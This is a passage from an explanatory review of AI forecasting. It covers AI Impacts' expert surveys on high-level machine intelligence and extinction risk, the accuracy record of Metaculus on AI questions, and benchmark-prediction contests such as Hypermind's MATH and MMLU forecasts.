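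These two figures also show how sensitive the median is to a few answers. People favour round numbers, and almost nobody answered between 5% and 10%. If another 2 or 3% of respondents had chosen 10%, the median would have doubled with hardly any change in overall opinion.

It is also unclear how literally to take a 5% answer. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, discusses the worry that people unused to probabilities may say 5% when they mean something far smaller, perhaps 0.01%. Many respondents did answer 0%, but a researcher who considered extinction barely possible might still have picked 1% or 5% to mean "small".

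Answers to other questions suggest that many respondents took the problem seriously but didn't consider it urgent. AI Impacts quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that a capable system pursuing a badly specified goal may sacrifice whatever the goal leaves out. Of those asked, 58% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. Only 27% thought it more valuable to work on at the time than other problems in AI, and 40% less valuable. The share who wanted society to give AI safety research more priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 69% in 2022.

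### Which surveys are comparable

The combined answers of the 352 researchers who responded in 2016 gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2061. In the 2022 survey, that date was 2059, only two years earlier, though the time remaining had shrunk from 45 years to 37. The two surveys are directly comparable on this question because both used the same definition of HLMI, drew on the same conferences and combined answers in the same way. Most of the 2022 respondents were new, and only 45 had also answered in 2016.

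The 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues is a poor third data point for a trend because it asked about a less demanding standard, which machines should meet sooner. Its respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would meet it by 2060. Either the researchers of 2019 were more pessimistic or they paid little attention to the definition, and the dates alone cannot show which. Their median probability of an extremely bad long-run outcome from such machines was 2%, but that question was also worded slightly differently.

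### How much the wording matters

Some respondents to the 2016 survey answered almost the same question in a different form. They first estimated when machines would be able to take over particular occupations, and then when this would be true of all occupations, meaning that for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Asterisk compares the resulting dates, 2061 for HLMI and 2138 for all occupations.

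The combined answers are inconsistent because they put full automation 77 years after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). A job consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every job. Full automation should therefore become possible no later than HLMI.

The later surveys found the same gap. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) presents the October 2023 survey. The journal version, by Korzekwa and co-authors, gives that survey's dates and the 2022 date for all occupations. The December 2024 figures come from a Hungarian press report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

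| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance that all occupations can be automated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| June–August 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Working through a list of occupations may have led respondents to think of the hardest jobs, whereas "every task" is more abstract. According to Portfolio, the organizers of the latest survey say it is unclear why the gap is so large. In his Asterisk article, Scott Alexander says he thinks most people have no settled view on such questions and make one up when asked, so small changes in wording can have large effects. He compares this to a 2010 poll in which more people supported letting "gays" serve in the American military than "homosexuals".

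The two formats for dates also produced different answers. In a 2016 question about classifying images that Alexander examined, respondents asked to name a year gave a 50% chance by 2020, while those asked for a probability gave a 50% chance by 2026.

AI Impacts left the occupation answers out of its 2059 figure and warned that this probably made the figure earlier than an overall estimate from the survey would be. Adamczewski would combine the occupation answers with those behind the 2059 figure in the main result, though he was only moderately confident that this is better. Asking the question another way moved the answer by a century, which is a good reason not to treat 2059 as what AI researchers believed in 2022.

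### Who answered

The response rate was 21% in 2016, 17% in 2022, 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. When Grace (2024) presented the 2023 results in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a commenter objected that researchers who are not worried about AI may not have opened the survey, and would have answered differently if they had.

Grace replied to this type of criticism in the AI Impacts FAQ, mostly with data from 2023. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and AI Impacts paid respondents so that people with no special interest in the topic would take part. About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any. Of those who answered at least one, 95% reached the end, so few people can have quit because the questions about extinction annoyed them.

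Her best evidence is that respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or a similar disaster, the same as the whole sample. The 5% figure therefore does not depend on respondents with a strong prior interest in AI risk. This does not fully answer the commenter, because respondents who had thought little about the subject may still differ from people who ignored the invitation.

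Response rates varied by group. Women took part at about 66% of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had taken their first degree in Asia took part at 84% of the average rate and expected HLMI earlier, so a representative sample might have given slightly earlier dates. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, researchers with more than 1,000 citations took part at 69% of the average rate, although seniority made little difference to views on the effects of HLMI. None of these biases looks as large as the effect of question wording.

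### Does building AI qualify people to forecast it?

Even a representative sample of AI researchers could be bad at forecasting. Machine-learning researchers lack the conditions that Armstrong and Sotala listed for good expert judgment, such as repeated tasks and quick feedback, as much as futurists do. Alexander points out that many respondents had built a new vision program or helped a robot arm assemble cars. They may never have thought about when machines would be able to do everything.

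In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace calls the forecasts rough estimates and sees little reason to think them highly reliable, but she gives two reasons for collecting them. First, the survey shows that some people who work on AI worry about extinction, which people used to deny. Second, governments have to act on some guess about the future, and she thinks the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever makes the decision.

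Her first reason concerns only what the respondents believe, so it holds even if they are very poor forecasters. Her second depends on their accuracy, and the only direct evidence about that comes from the survey's shorter-range questions.

### The milestone record

AI Impacts asked respondents in 2016 and 2022 about 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a best-selling novel. In 2023 Alexander compared the median dates with what had happened, relying on his own judgment and that of a panel.

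The 2016 respondents did well. They expected AI to write a good high-school history essay in 2023 and to play well enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2019, and Alexander judged both dates exactly right. He counted six predictions as too early and six as too late. Taken literally, the dates he lists make at least seven too early and six too late, which is still a fairly even split. The only result far outside what the respondents thought likely was AI's failure to beat the best humans at the video game Angry Birds, which they had been 90% sure it would do by then.

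The 2022 respondents did much worse. Nine milestones arrived earlier than they predicted, and none arrived on time or late. They had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving so early. (Alexander describes these eight as outside the 90% confidence interval, but the range between the 10% and 90% years is an 80% interval.) A well-calibrated group would expect about three of 32 milestones ever to arrive before their 10% dates.

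Some of the nine milestones had already been reached when the survey began. Pluribus, a poker program, had beaten top professionals in 2019, but the median prediction for that milestone was 2027. AI had been able to group unfamiliar objects into classes and write simple Python programs since 2021, but the respondents predicted 2025 for both. Perhaps they assumed that nobody would ask about something already achieved. Alexander tested this explanation on five milestones that the judges credited to ChatGPT, which came out about four months after the survey closed. The respondents had expected these to take between four and ten years, so they did badly even on milestones that had not yet been reached.

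They were also poor at predicting the order in which AI would reach the milestones. The correlation between the predicted and actual order was only 0.1 to 0.2. Angry Birds was again the milestone they expected soonest, but AI had still not reached it in 2023.

There are reasons to judge the forecasts less harshly. Five of the nine misses came from a single product, so they are more like one large surprise than five separate mistakes. The grading is also debatable. The judges decided that ChatGPT could answer factual questions better than an expert with a search engine, although the 2022 version often made facts up. Alexander counts transcribing speech and turning a video into a 3D model as achieved when he grades the 2016 respondents, but not when he grades those of 2022. Counting both tasks as achieved for both groups would raise the number of early arrivals for the 2022 group from nine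 to eleven, while counting neither would lower the 2016 number from six to four.

### Dates that recede

Alexander explains the difference between the two groups starting with Platt's Law, a joke that forecasters always predict transformative AI about thirty years ahead. He suspects that respondents chose timelines that sounded reasonable, such as three years for something easy, five to ten for something harder and fifty for something very hard. In his account, they used the same timelines in 2016 and 2022, so they looked accurate in the year when those timelines happened to be right.

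He checked this by comparing the two sets of predictions. If respondents had kept predicting the same calendar year for a milestone, its date would not have moved between the surveys, and if they had kept predicting that it was the same number of years away, its date would have moved by six years. The median movement was three years. The predicted date for folding laundry moved from 2021 to 2027, and the date for beating the best StarCraft players moved from 2020 to 2025.

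When a milestone fails to arrive on time, moving the predicted date back is often the right response. A forecaster who thinks a milestone has a 13% chance of being reached in any given year, however long people have already been trying, will always put it about five years away. This reasoning justifies the later dates for laundry and StarCraft, which Alexander counted as unachieved in 2023, but not for poker, where the predicted date moved back eight years although a program had already reached the milestone.

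The predicted dates for three very hard milestones moved much earlier. Matching the top competitors in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, moved from 2051 to 2027. Proving theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal moved from 2066 to 2037, and writing a best-selling novel moved from 2046 to 2032.

The Putnam milestone has since been reached. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, compared with 90 for the best human entrant. This was two years earlier than the 2022 respondents predicted and 26 years earlier than the 2016 respondents predicted, so the 2022 forecast was much more accurate on this milestone. Several other milestones, such as translating as well as a fluent amateur or reading a text aloud indistinguishably from a human, have no agreed test, so whether they have been reached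 depends on the judge.

When Alexander graded the 2022 respondents in 2023, he counted 23 milestones as unachieved, 15 of which had median dates of 2027 or sooner. Almost none of the dates had passed, so he could identify only milestones achieved earlier than predicted. A regrading at the end of 2027 would be a fairer test.

### The 2023 and 2024 surveys

AI Impacts repeated the survey in October 2023, inviting authors from six publication venues instead of two. The 50% date for HLMI moved to 2047, which Korzekwa and co-authors describe as 13 years earlier than in 2022 (they appear to use 2060 for that survey, a year later than AI Impacts first reported). The date for automating all occupations moved 48 years earlier. The wider pool may explain part of the change, since groups of researchers differ in their expectations. But the change was far larger than any between 2016 and 2022, and it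 came just after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, which had made the milestone predictions look very slow.

The combined 2023 forecast gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2027. Respondents gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI would be able to build a payment-processing website from scratch, and the same for downloading and fine-tuning a language model without help.

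AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 responses and kept 1,580 after removing people invited by mistake. The 50% date for HLMI was 2042, another five years earlier, so the expected wait had fallen from 37 years to 18 in about two and a half years.

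On the question about extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, the median rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, and the mean in 2024 was 18.3%. Across all three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%. The median was again close to the boundary between two popular answers, so its doubling may reflect a small change in opinion. The 18.3% mean is not comparable with the 14% from 2022 in the table of long-run effects, because the 14% comes from a question that assumes HLMI will exist.

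The results were 21 months old when they came out. The organizers also thought the sample probably included too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which had been publishing less and less at the venues where AI Impacts finds people to survey.

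## Forecasting platforms and their record on AI questions

Unlike survey respondents, people on a forecasting platform can revise their forecasts whenever they like, including in response to news, and anyone can look up the combined forecast. Platforms also ask many questions that settle within months, so outsiders can score their record. Most published scores for AI questions are for Metaculus forecasts.

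### How Metaculus combines forecasts

On a yes-or-no question, each Metaculus user enters a probability and can change or withdraw it until the question closes. The site's "community prediction" is the median of these forecasts, with more weight given to recent ones. In an example from Metaculus, Alex forecasts 80% and Bailey 60% on the first day, so the community prediction is 70%. Cedar joins with 20% on the second day, and the community prediction falls to 60%. Bailey withdraws at the end of the third day, and it falls to 50%, halfway between Alex's and Cedar's forecasts.

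A simple average would have fallen to 53% when Cedar joined, and to 47% if Cedar had said 1% instead. The median would have been 60% in both cases. Using the median protects the forecast against a few wild answers, but how extreme a forecaster's view is makes no difference, even when there is a good reason for it.

On Metaculus, a forecast loses weight as newer ones arrive, not as time passes, according to *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best*, an analysis by an employee of the site. Old forecasts therefore soon count for little on a busy question, but they can still count after many months on one that few people forecast. Some AI questions attracted few people. On a separate part of the site devoted to AI, the typical question had only 12 predictions a quarter of the way through its life, compared with 39 for AI questions on the main site.

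During the period this record covers, the site also calculated a "Metaculus prediction". It gave more weight to users who had earned more points on past questions, then "extremised" the result by pushing the probability away from 50%. The exact formula was proprietary, but a simple way to extremise is to square the odds. A probability of 70% is odds of 7 to 3, which become 49 to 9, or 84%. The usual reason for extremising is that if several people each say 70% based on different evidence, someone with all their evidence should be more confident than any of them. If they all rely on the same evidence, or are already overconfident, extremising makes the forecast worse. Metaculus retired the Metaculus prediction in November 2024.

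On questions in general, the weighting made little difference to accuracy. For questions that settled in 2021, the weighted prediction had a Brier score of 0.107 and the community prediction 0.108. On about 1,000 yes-or-no questions, the Metaculus employee found that the five users with the best reputations did worse, as a group, than everyone else combined. Even the top 30 never clearly beat the full crowd. These findings depend on whether the site's reputation score is a good measure of skill, which the employee was not sure about.

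### Forecasting without money at stake

In a prediction market, people trade shares that pay, say, a dollar if an event happens, and the price serves as the forecast. If a share costs 60 cents, someone who thinks the event is 80% likely expects to profit by buying, which pushes the price up. Traders with more money or more confidence can therefore move the forecast further. Metaculus users don't buy or stake anything. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* says they are motivated by leaderboards, tournament prizes and the wish to be right.

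Metaculus users enter forecasts without staking money, which is an advantage for distant events. A trader with a strong view about AI in 2040 may have to tie up money for years to act on it. But Metaculus users also lose no money when they forget about a forecast, so stale forecasts can linger.

Metaculus says that its forecasts of the 2022 American midterm elections beat real-money markets. This is the company's own claim about a single set of elections. Election forecasters also have plenty of polling and past results to draw on, so the claim is weak evidence of how accurate Metaculus is on AI questions.

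### The evidence available in 2022

The only analysis of Metaculus's record on AI available in 2022 was published in July 2021 by Charles Dillon, a volunteer for the research organization Rethink Priorities. He collected 259 AI questions, most of them still open. To avoid scoring forecasts made when the answer was already obvious, he used the community prediction a quarter of the way through each question's life.

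Dillon found 41 settled questions that asked whether some development would happen by a given date. All ran for less than a year, and half for 77 days or less. The crowd's probabilities added up to about 17 developments, but 11 happened. If the probabilities had been right and the questions independent, the chance of 11 or fewer would have been 2.5%. But AI questions are not independent, because a general slowdown affects many of them at once. The more cautious forecasters, at the crowd's 25th percentile, expected about 14 developments, and on their probabilities the chance of 11 or fewer was 25%. He concluded that there was weak evidence that the crowd expected too many developments.

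The crowd's Brier score on these questions was 0.2027, almost exactly the 0.2032 it should have expected if its probabilities were right. Such a close match suggests good calibration, but it can also occur when forecasts are biased in one direction. For example, a forecaster who gave each of the 41 developments a 43% chance would expect 17 or 18 of them to happen and a score of about 0.245. Only 11 happened, so she would have scored 0.22, better than she expected, even though she overestimated how many would happen.

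A forecaster who gave every development a 27% chance, the share that actually happened, would have scored 0.196, slightly better than the crowd. Nobody knew that share in advance, but the crowd still lost at least as much through poor calibration as it gained by distinguishing likely developments from unlikely ones.

Its forecasts of quantities had a different fault, which was that the crowd was far too sure of its numbers. The crowd's middle 50% range should have contained the answers to about 8 of the 16 settled numeric questions, but it contained only 2. Both of those questions were about how many papers researchers would publish on a topic in a year, which a forecaster can estimate by extending a trend. The forecasts showed no sign of bias, since 8 answers came out on the side of faster or less safe progress and 8 on the other side.

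Some of the surprises had little to do with AI's capabilities. Demand from bitcoin miners drove up the price of graphics chips, which made one forecast very inaccurate. Progress on some tasks stalled because nobody seemed to have tried to improve on them.

### Why early arrivals mislead

Dillon's results for questions about dates seem at first to contradict the rest. Seven of the 41 questions had settled, and in six of those the event came earlier than the crowd's median. In five, it came before the date by which the crowd gave it a 25% chance of happening. A reader could easily conclude that AI was moving much faster than Metaculus users thought.

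A question about when something will happen resolves only once it has happened. Suppose forecasters correctly give each of 100 milestones a 10% chance of arriving within a year and a median arrival time of ten years. After one year, about 10 will have arrived, all far ahead of their medians. Anyone who scores only those 10 will find a large bias toward late dates, even though the forecasts were correct.

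Dillon dealt with this by looking at all 41 questions and asking how many the crowd would have expected to settle by then.

| Crowd's probability that the event would have happened by then | Questions | Happened |
|---|---|---|
| Below 25% | 30 | 3 |
| 25% to 50% | 4 | 1 |
| 50% to 75% | 2 | 1 |
| 75% or more | 5 | 2 |

Even at the lowest probability in each range, nearly 6 of the 11 events in the last three rows would be expected to happen, and 4 did. If anything, the crowd expected these events too soon. But the sample is very small, and comments on one of the questions suggested that it should already have resolved yes.

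Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, showed that yes-or-no questions with deadlines have the same problem, because they can resolve "yes" at any time but "no" only at the deadline. He simulated 100,000 events and a forecaster who knew the exact probability of each. The forecasts looked too low when he scored them before all the deadlines had passed, but this bias disappeared once they had.

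Lehmann then examined 2,018 settled Metaculus questions on all subjects. Only 35 had deadlines still to come, but including them raised the frequency of events at a given forecast by about 1.5 percentage points. His remedy is to leave such questions out. Metaculus already corrects for the problem in its public track record.

Leaving them out removes the bias but not the delay, and some questions stay open long after their deadlines. The person who wrote many of the AI questions told Dillon that he would settle up to 40 overdue ones within weeks, but eighteen months later he had not done so.

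### The "near chance" dispute

In March 2023 Vasco Grilo, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, noted that the community prediction on Metaculus' track-record page had a Brier score of 0.126 on all questions but 0.237 on those in the "artificial intelligence" category. Predicting 50% every time would score 0.25, so Grilo wrote that the community's AI forecasts performed close to random ones. He added that the weighted prediction scored much better in the same category, at 0.168.

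Three members of Metaculus' staff, Peter Mühlbacher, Peter Scoblic and Will Aldred, published a reply. Their main objection was that Grilo's category left out many AI questions. Metaculus pooled four categories and got these results, in which lower scores are better:

| Questions | Community prediction | Weighted prediction | Uninformed forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 yes-or-no questions (Brier score) | 0.207 | 0.182 | 0.25 |
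| 88 questions about dates and quantities (CRPS) | 0.096 | 0.103 | 0.172 |

The staff members also argued that 0.207 is a respectable score on hard questions. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster scores worse than that, on average, on questions whose true probability is between 30% and 70%. When they simulated the 64 questions assuming the crowd's average probabilities were exactly right, the crowd still scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time.

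This is a good defence of the crowd's calibration, but Grilo's complaint was about how informative its forecasts were, and even perfectly calibrated forecasts can be uninformative. The simulation also cannot show that the crowd was well calibrated, only that 64 questions are too few to prove it wasn't.

Grilo returned to the subject in April 2023 with *Metaculus' predictions are much better than low-information priors*. He tested a rule that anyone could apply without knowing about AI, which was to forecast roughly the share of earlier questions in the same categories that had ended in "yes". The rule scored 0.248 on AI questions, hardly better than always saying 50%. The community prediction scored 0.210 and the weighted one 0.160, so both contained real information. (Metaculus' analysis gives 0.182 for the weighted prediction, also on 64 questions, and the reason for the difference is unclear.)

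He still doubted that the community prediction was much use. A forecaster would score 0.210 by saying 54% for everything that happens and 46% for everything that doesn't, and replacing 50% with either number would rarely change a decision. But a crowd could also score 0.21 by saying 50% on three quarters of the questions and giving well-calibrated forecasts of 10% or 90% on the rest, and the forecasts on that last quarter would be very useful.

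Metaculus suspected that AI questions are harder than most. Grilo's rule provides a partial check. It scored almost the same on all questions (0.247) as on AI questions (0.248), so outcomes closer to an even split do not explain the crowd's worse score on AI. AI questions could still be harder if forecasters had less useful evidence about them.

Accuracy also depended on how far ahead people were forecasting. In the category that started the dispute, the community prediction scored 0.240 six months before a question settled (21 questions) and 0.254 a year before (13 questions). The weighted prediction scored 0.119 and 0.107 at the same two points. "Near chance" is therefore a fair description of the simple median on yes-or-no AI questions more than a few months ahead, though this is based on very few cases. It is wrong for the weighted prediction and for forecasts of dates and quantities.

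On dates and quantities, however, the weighting made the CRPS slightly worse and the log score, which penalises overconfidence more severely, worse by a larger margin. In the comments, Metaculus explained that the crowd had been overconfident on the AI questions it got most wrong, and that extremising had made this worse. This fits Dillon's finding that 14 of 16 numeric answers fell outside the crowd's middle range.

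A commenter pointed out that Metaculus had an obvious interest in the outcome and asked for the data and code. The reply referred to the site's public data interface and included an offer to share the code. Grilo took his scores from Metaculus' own track-record page, so his similar figure for the community prediction is not an independent check.

Metaculus also acknowledged that a good average across its AI questions does not guarantee a good forecast of any particular one. The questions cover funding, laws, export bans and the popularity of research fields as well as what AI systems can do.

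### Benchmarks and everything else

Averages over such different subjects can also hide errors in opposite directions. Javier Prieto of Open Philanthropy found this when he examined a cash-prize tournament that his employer had commissioned from Metaculus in 2019. Its 111 questions covered periods from six months to more than six years ahead, and 69 had settled by June 2023.

In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) checked where the true answer to each settled question fell in the weighted prediction's distribution when the question closed. If forecasters are unbiased and well calibrated, the answers should be spread evenly across the percentiles, with a tenth below the 10th percentile and half below the median. Over all 69 questions, he could not distinguish the results from an even spread, but he found a pattern when he separated the questions by subject.

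| Subject | What the questions asked about | Forecasts compared with outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Best scores on standard AI tests | Too low |
| Compute | Performance per dollar of the best graphics chips, total power of the 500 top supercomputers | Too high |
| Publications | Number of new papers in parts of machine learning | Too high |
| Economy | Market value of technology companies and similar measures | Slightly too high, but possibly by chance |

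These errors can cancel out. Suppose half the questions are about benchmarks, and their answers all fall above the median forecast, spread evenly over the top half of the distribution. The other half are about publications, and their answers are spread evenly over the bottom half. Together, the answers cover the whole distribution evenly, as they would for an unbiased forecaster, even though every forecast was biased.

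Prieto's results are consistent with AI improving surprisingly fast on well-defined tests while its wider effects lag behind. He was cautious about this reading because some of the non-benchmark measures have little to do with AI progress. The top supercomputers mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers posted in six months may depend on conference deadlines. He was more confident about the benchmarks, and later said he was about 80% sure that Metaculus had underestimated progress on them up to then.

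Dillon had found that the crowd expected too many developments, but many of his questions required someone to achieve a particular thing, and sometimes publish it in a particular form, within a few months. Forecasters can overestimate how soon anyone will get round to a given task while underestimating how fast the best benchmark scores will rise. A forecaster who wants to use this record to correct a date for human-level AI has to decide whether its arrival will be more like a rise in benchmark scores, which would move the date earlier, or more like the achievements Dillon asked about, which would move it later.

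The tournament forecasts were not very accurate overall. In Prieto's version of the log score, in which higher is better and an uninformed forecast scores 0, they averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all such questions on Metaculus. About 70% of the forecasts beat the uninformed one. A Metaculus employee replied that this share is a harsh test, since even a perfect forecast for the sum of two dice beats one that gives every total equal probability only two times in three. He also thought it unfair to compare scores at closing time, because many of these questions closed more than a year before the answer was known, which is unusual on the site.

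The misses were often large. When forecasts were too optimistic, the true value was more likely to be below their 10th percentile than between that and the median. Neither having more forecasters on a question nor forecasting further ahead made a measurable difference.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Recent scores for Metaculus as a whole are much better than those for AI questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the community prediction with three AI models on 568 settled yes-or-no questions. The community scored 0.084, and the models scored between 0.161 and 0.183. The questions were not specifically about AI, so the result does not show that Metaculus users have become better at forecasting AI.

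The 421 forecasters in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* answered a one-off survey instead of using a forecasting platform. The organizers recruited them mostly through social media and an AI newsletter. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, far earlier than the researchers AI Impacts had surveyed.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
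|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems; human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
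| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

These forecasters did well on benchmarks. Their forecasts were too low on Cybench and OSWorld and too high on SWE-bench Verified, but very close on the other two. They did worse on the last two measures in the table, overestimating the share of Americans who would name technology more than threefold and expecting only about half the revenue that the companies reached. Part of the revenue error came from the survey, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion that used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The true figure at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but Epoch AI calculates that tripling even the correct figure would give only $19.2 billion. In the earlier tournament, forecasters had instead been slightly too optimistic about the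 economic measures.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, recommends using accuracy on near-term questions to decide whose long-range forecasts deserve more weight. The 2025 survey provided little basis for doing this, because people who expected HLMI by 2030 made bolder benchmark forecasts than people who expected it later but were about equally accurate. Epoch AI also points out that someone can expect rapid progress on benchmarks and still give a late date for HLMI if they think benchmarks are a poor measure of how close it is.

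## Contests to predict benchmark scores

Epoch AI reviewed forecasts of 2025 benchmark scores made by people who had seen several years of rapid progress. Entrants in a similar 2021 contest had seen much less, and two of their four forecasts proved badly wrong within a year.

### The Hypermind contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of AI progress from Hypermind. Between 60 and 70 people gave probability distributions for the best score any AI system would have reached on each of four benchmarks by 30 June in each of the next four years. The contest stayed open until the end of September.

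The benchmarks were:

- MATH, which Steinhardt's group had released that year. It consists of problems from contests for strong high-school students, and the solver has to produce an answer instead of choosing one from a list. An invented problem in the same style asks how many divisors of 360 are perfect squares (the answer is 4).
- MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, from high-school to professional level.
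- Something Something v2, a set of short videos of people handling everyday objects. The system has to recognize the action.
- Adversarial CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, such as frogs and trucks. An attacker slightly alters the pixels to make the system choose the wrong category.

In 2023, Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Kelsey Piper described the difficulty of MATH and MMLU on their blog, Planned Obsolescence. University students scored between 40% and 90% on MATH, while the best model in early 2021 scored about 7%. On MMLU, random guessing scores 25%, GPT-3 scored 44% in 2020, and experts in each subject would score about 90%.

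| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results for MATH and MMLU both fell outside the forecasters' 90% credible intervals. The forecasters had thought it extremely unlikely that any model would score even 20% on MATH. If all four intervals had been accurate and the benchmarks independent, the chance of two or more misses would have been about 5%.

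Adversarial CIFAR-10 was the only benchmark on which progress was slower than the forecasters expected, and the only one that measured resistance to attack. Steinhardt found it somewhat worrying that abilities were improving faster than safety.

### Were the forecasters to blame?

Some faults in the contest might explain the misses. Hypermind's interface limited how wide a distribution could be, so some entrants could not express all their uncertainty. The prizes were also small. Each benchmark had a pool of $5,000 for all four years, or about $20 per person per question.

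Eli Lifland, a member of Samotsvety who had published his own forecasts, gave a 40% chance that the MMLU result would have been inside his 90% interval if the interface had not limited how wide his forecast could be. But on MATH he had not used all the width available, and he was 90% sure that even with a better interface his 95th percentile would have been below the result of 50.3%.

Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting team with a strong record, about $2,500 to forecast the best MATH score in 2026. The team put 50.3%, the score AI actually reached in June 2022, at around its 75th percentile, which meant only about a 25% chance of a higher score in 2026. The contest's interface and prizes can't explain this low forecast, because the team was well paid and its software allowed any distribution.

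The forecasters were also somewhat unlucky with the date. Google announced Minerva, the model that scored 50.3%, on 30 June 2022, the last day that counted. If it had waited one more day, the record would still have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have looked slightly too high. But the forecasters would then have been wrong about the following year, for which they had predicted 21%. They did not expect a score above 50% until 2025. The date did not affect the miss on MMLU, because DeepMind had published the record score, from its Chinchilla model, three months earlier.

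AI researchers would probably not have done better. In 2021 Steinhardt was surprised that the forecasters expected more than 50% on MATH by 2025, and he called it "wild" that their trend would lead to about 80% by 2028. In September 2024 OpenAI announced that o1 had scored about 95%. When Steinhardt's group released MATH, at least one person told them that the benchmark was pointless because it was so far beyond current models. Steinhardt suspected that the typical researcher expected even slower progress than he did, but almost no researchers had recorded forecasts that could confirm this.

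Forecasters could have known in 2021 that scores on MATH might jump. Researchers had tested only a few models on it, and scores on new language benchmarks often rise quickly once more people work on them. The AI researcher Owain Evans gave the example of LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, on which the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. With hindsight, he thought forecasters should have given more than a 5% chance to a score as high as 80% on MATH. Lifland agreed that he had paid too little attention to the base rate of such jumps.

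"Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" gave a reason to expect slow progress. It reported that accuracy rose very slowly as models got larger, and said that substantial progress would require better algorithms. The claim about algorithms was largely right, since Minerva's score depended on new methods as well as size, but researchers found those methods within about a year and a half.

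The implications of a miss like this for forecasts of transformative AI are less clear. Lifland had given roughly a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2060 and a little over 10% by 2036. Partly because of the MATH results, he moved his median to about 2050 and his probability for 2036 to about 20%. He warned against reading too much into a few benchmarks, since Dillon's analysis of Metaculus had found weak evidence that forecasters there overestimated AI progress. He also called his method brittle, because he had no clear idea which abilities AI still lacked or what evidence would show that it was gaining them.

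### Steinhardt's forecast for 2023

Steinhardt urged other AI researchers to record forecasts and published his own in July 2022. *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022) describes a one-hour exercise in which he and his research group predicted what the best MATH and MMLU scores would be on 30 June 2023.

For MATH, they began by asking why Minerva had done so well. Google had given the model extra training in mathematics and prompted it with worked examples so that it wrote out its reasoning step by step (chain-of-thought prompting). Google also had the model attempt each problem many times and took the most common answer. This majority vote alone added almost 17 points.

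The group then looked for further improvements and estimated how much each could add. A smaller version of Minerva had solved at least 68% of the problems at least once in 256 attempts, 25 points more than it scored by majority vote. A better way of choosing among its answers could therefore add up to 25 points, and Steinhardt could easily imagine a gain of 8.

Another possible improvement was to train on more data, since the Chinchilla paper implied that Google had trained PaLM on too little for its size. Steinhardt estimated that correcting this would help as much as making the model four times larger. Making Minerva 8.7 times larger had added 7 points, so he expected a gain of about 4.

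The table shows his main estimates, in percentage points. The last column gives his guesses, made a year later, about what had actually raised the record (Steinhardt 2023, *AI forecasting two years in*).

| Source of improvement | Gain he expected | Gain he estimated afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A better method than majority vote | 8, possibly 25 | 0 |
| More training on mathematics | about 5 | −1 |
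| Better step-by-step reasoning | 3 to 5, possibly 10 | 8 |
| Enough training data for a model of PaLM's size | 4 | 4 |
| A larger model | about 2 | 5 |
| Extra training data for the larger model | not considered | 2 |

The expected gains add up to about 23 points. Steinhardt thought the most reasonable median was a gain of 21 points, to 71%, if a large organization tried to improve on Minerva.

He checked this against the trend. The record had risen from 6.9% in March 2021 to 50.3% in June 2022, and he estimated that the same pace would bring it to about 85% in another year. But progress on benchmarks usually slows after the first big jump, so he guessed that it would be 60% as fast as before, which again gave 71%.

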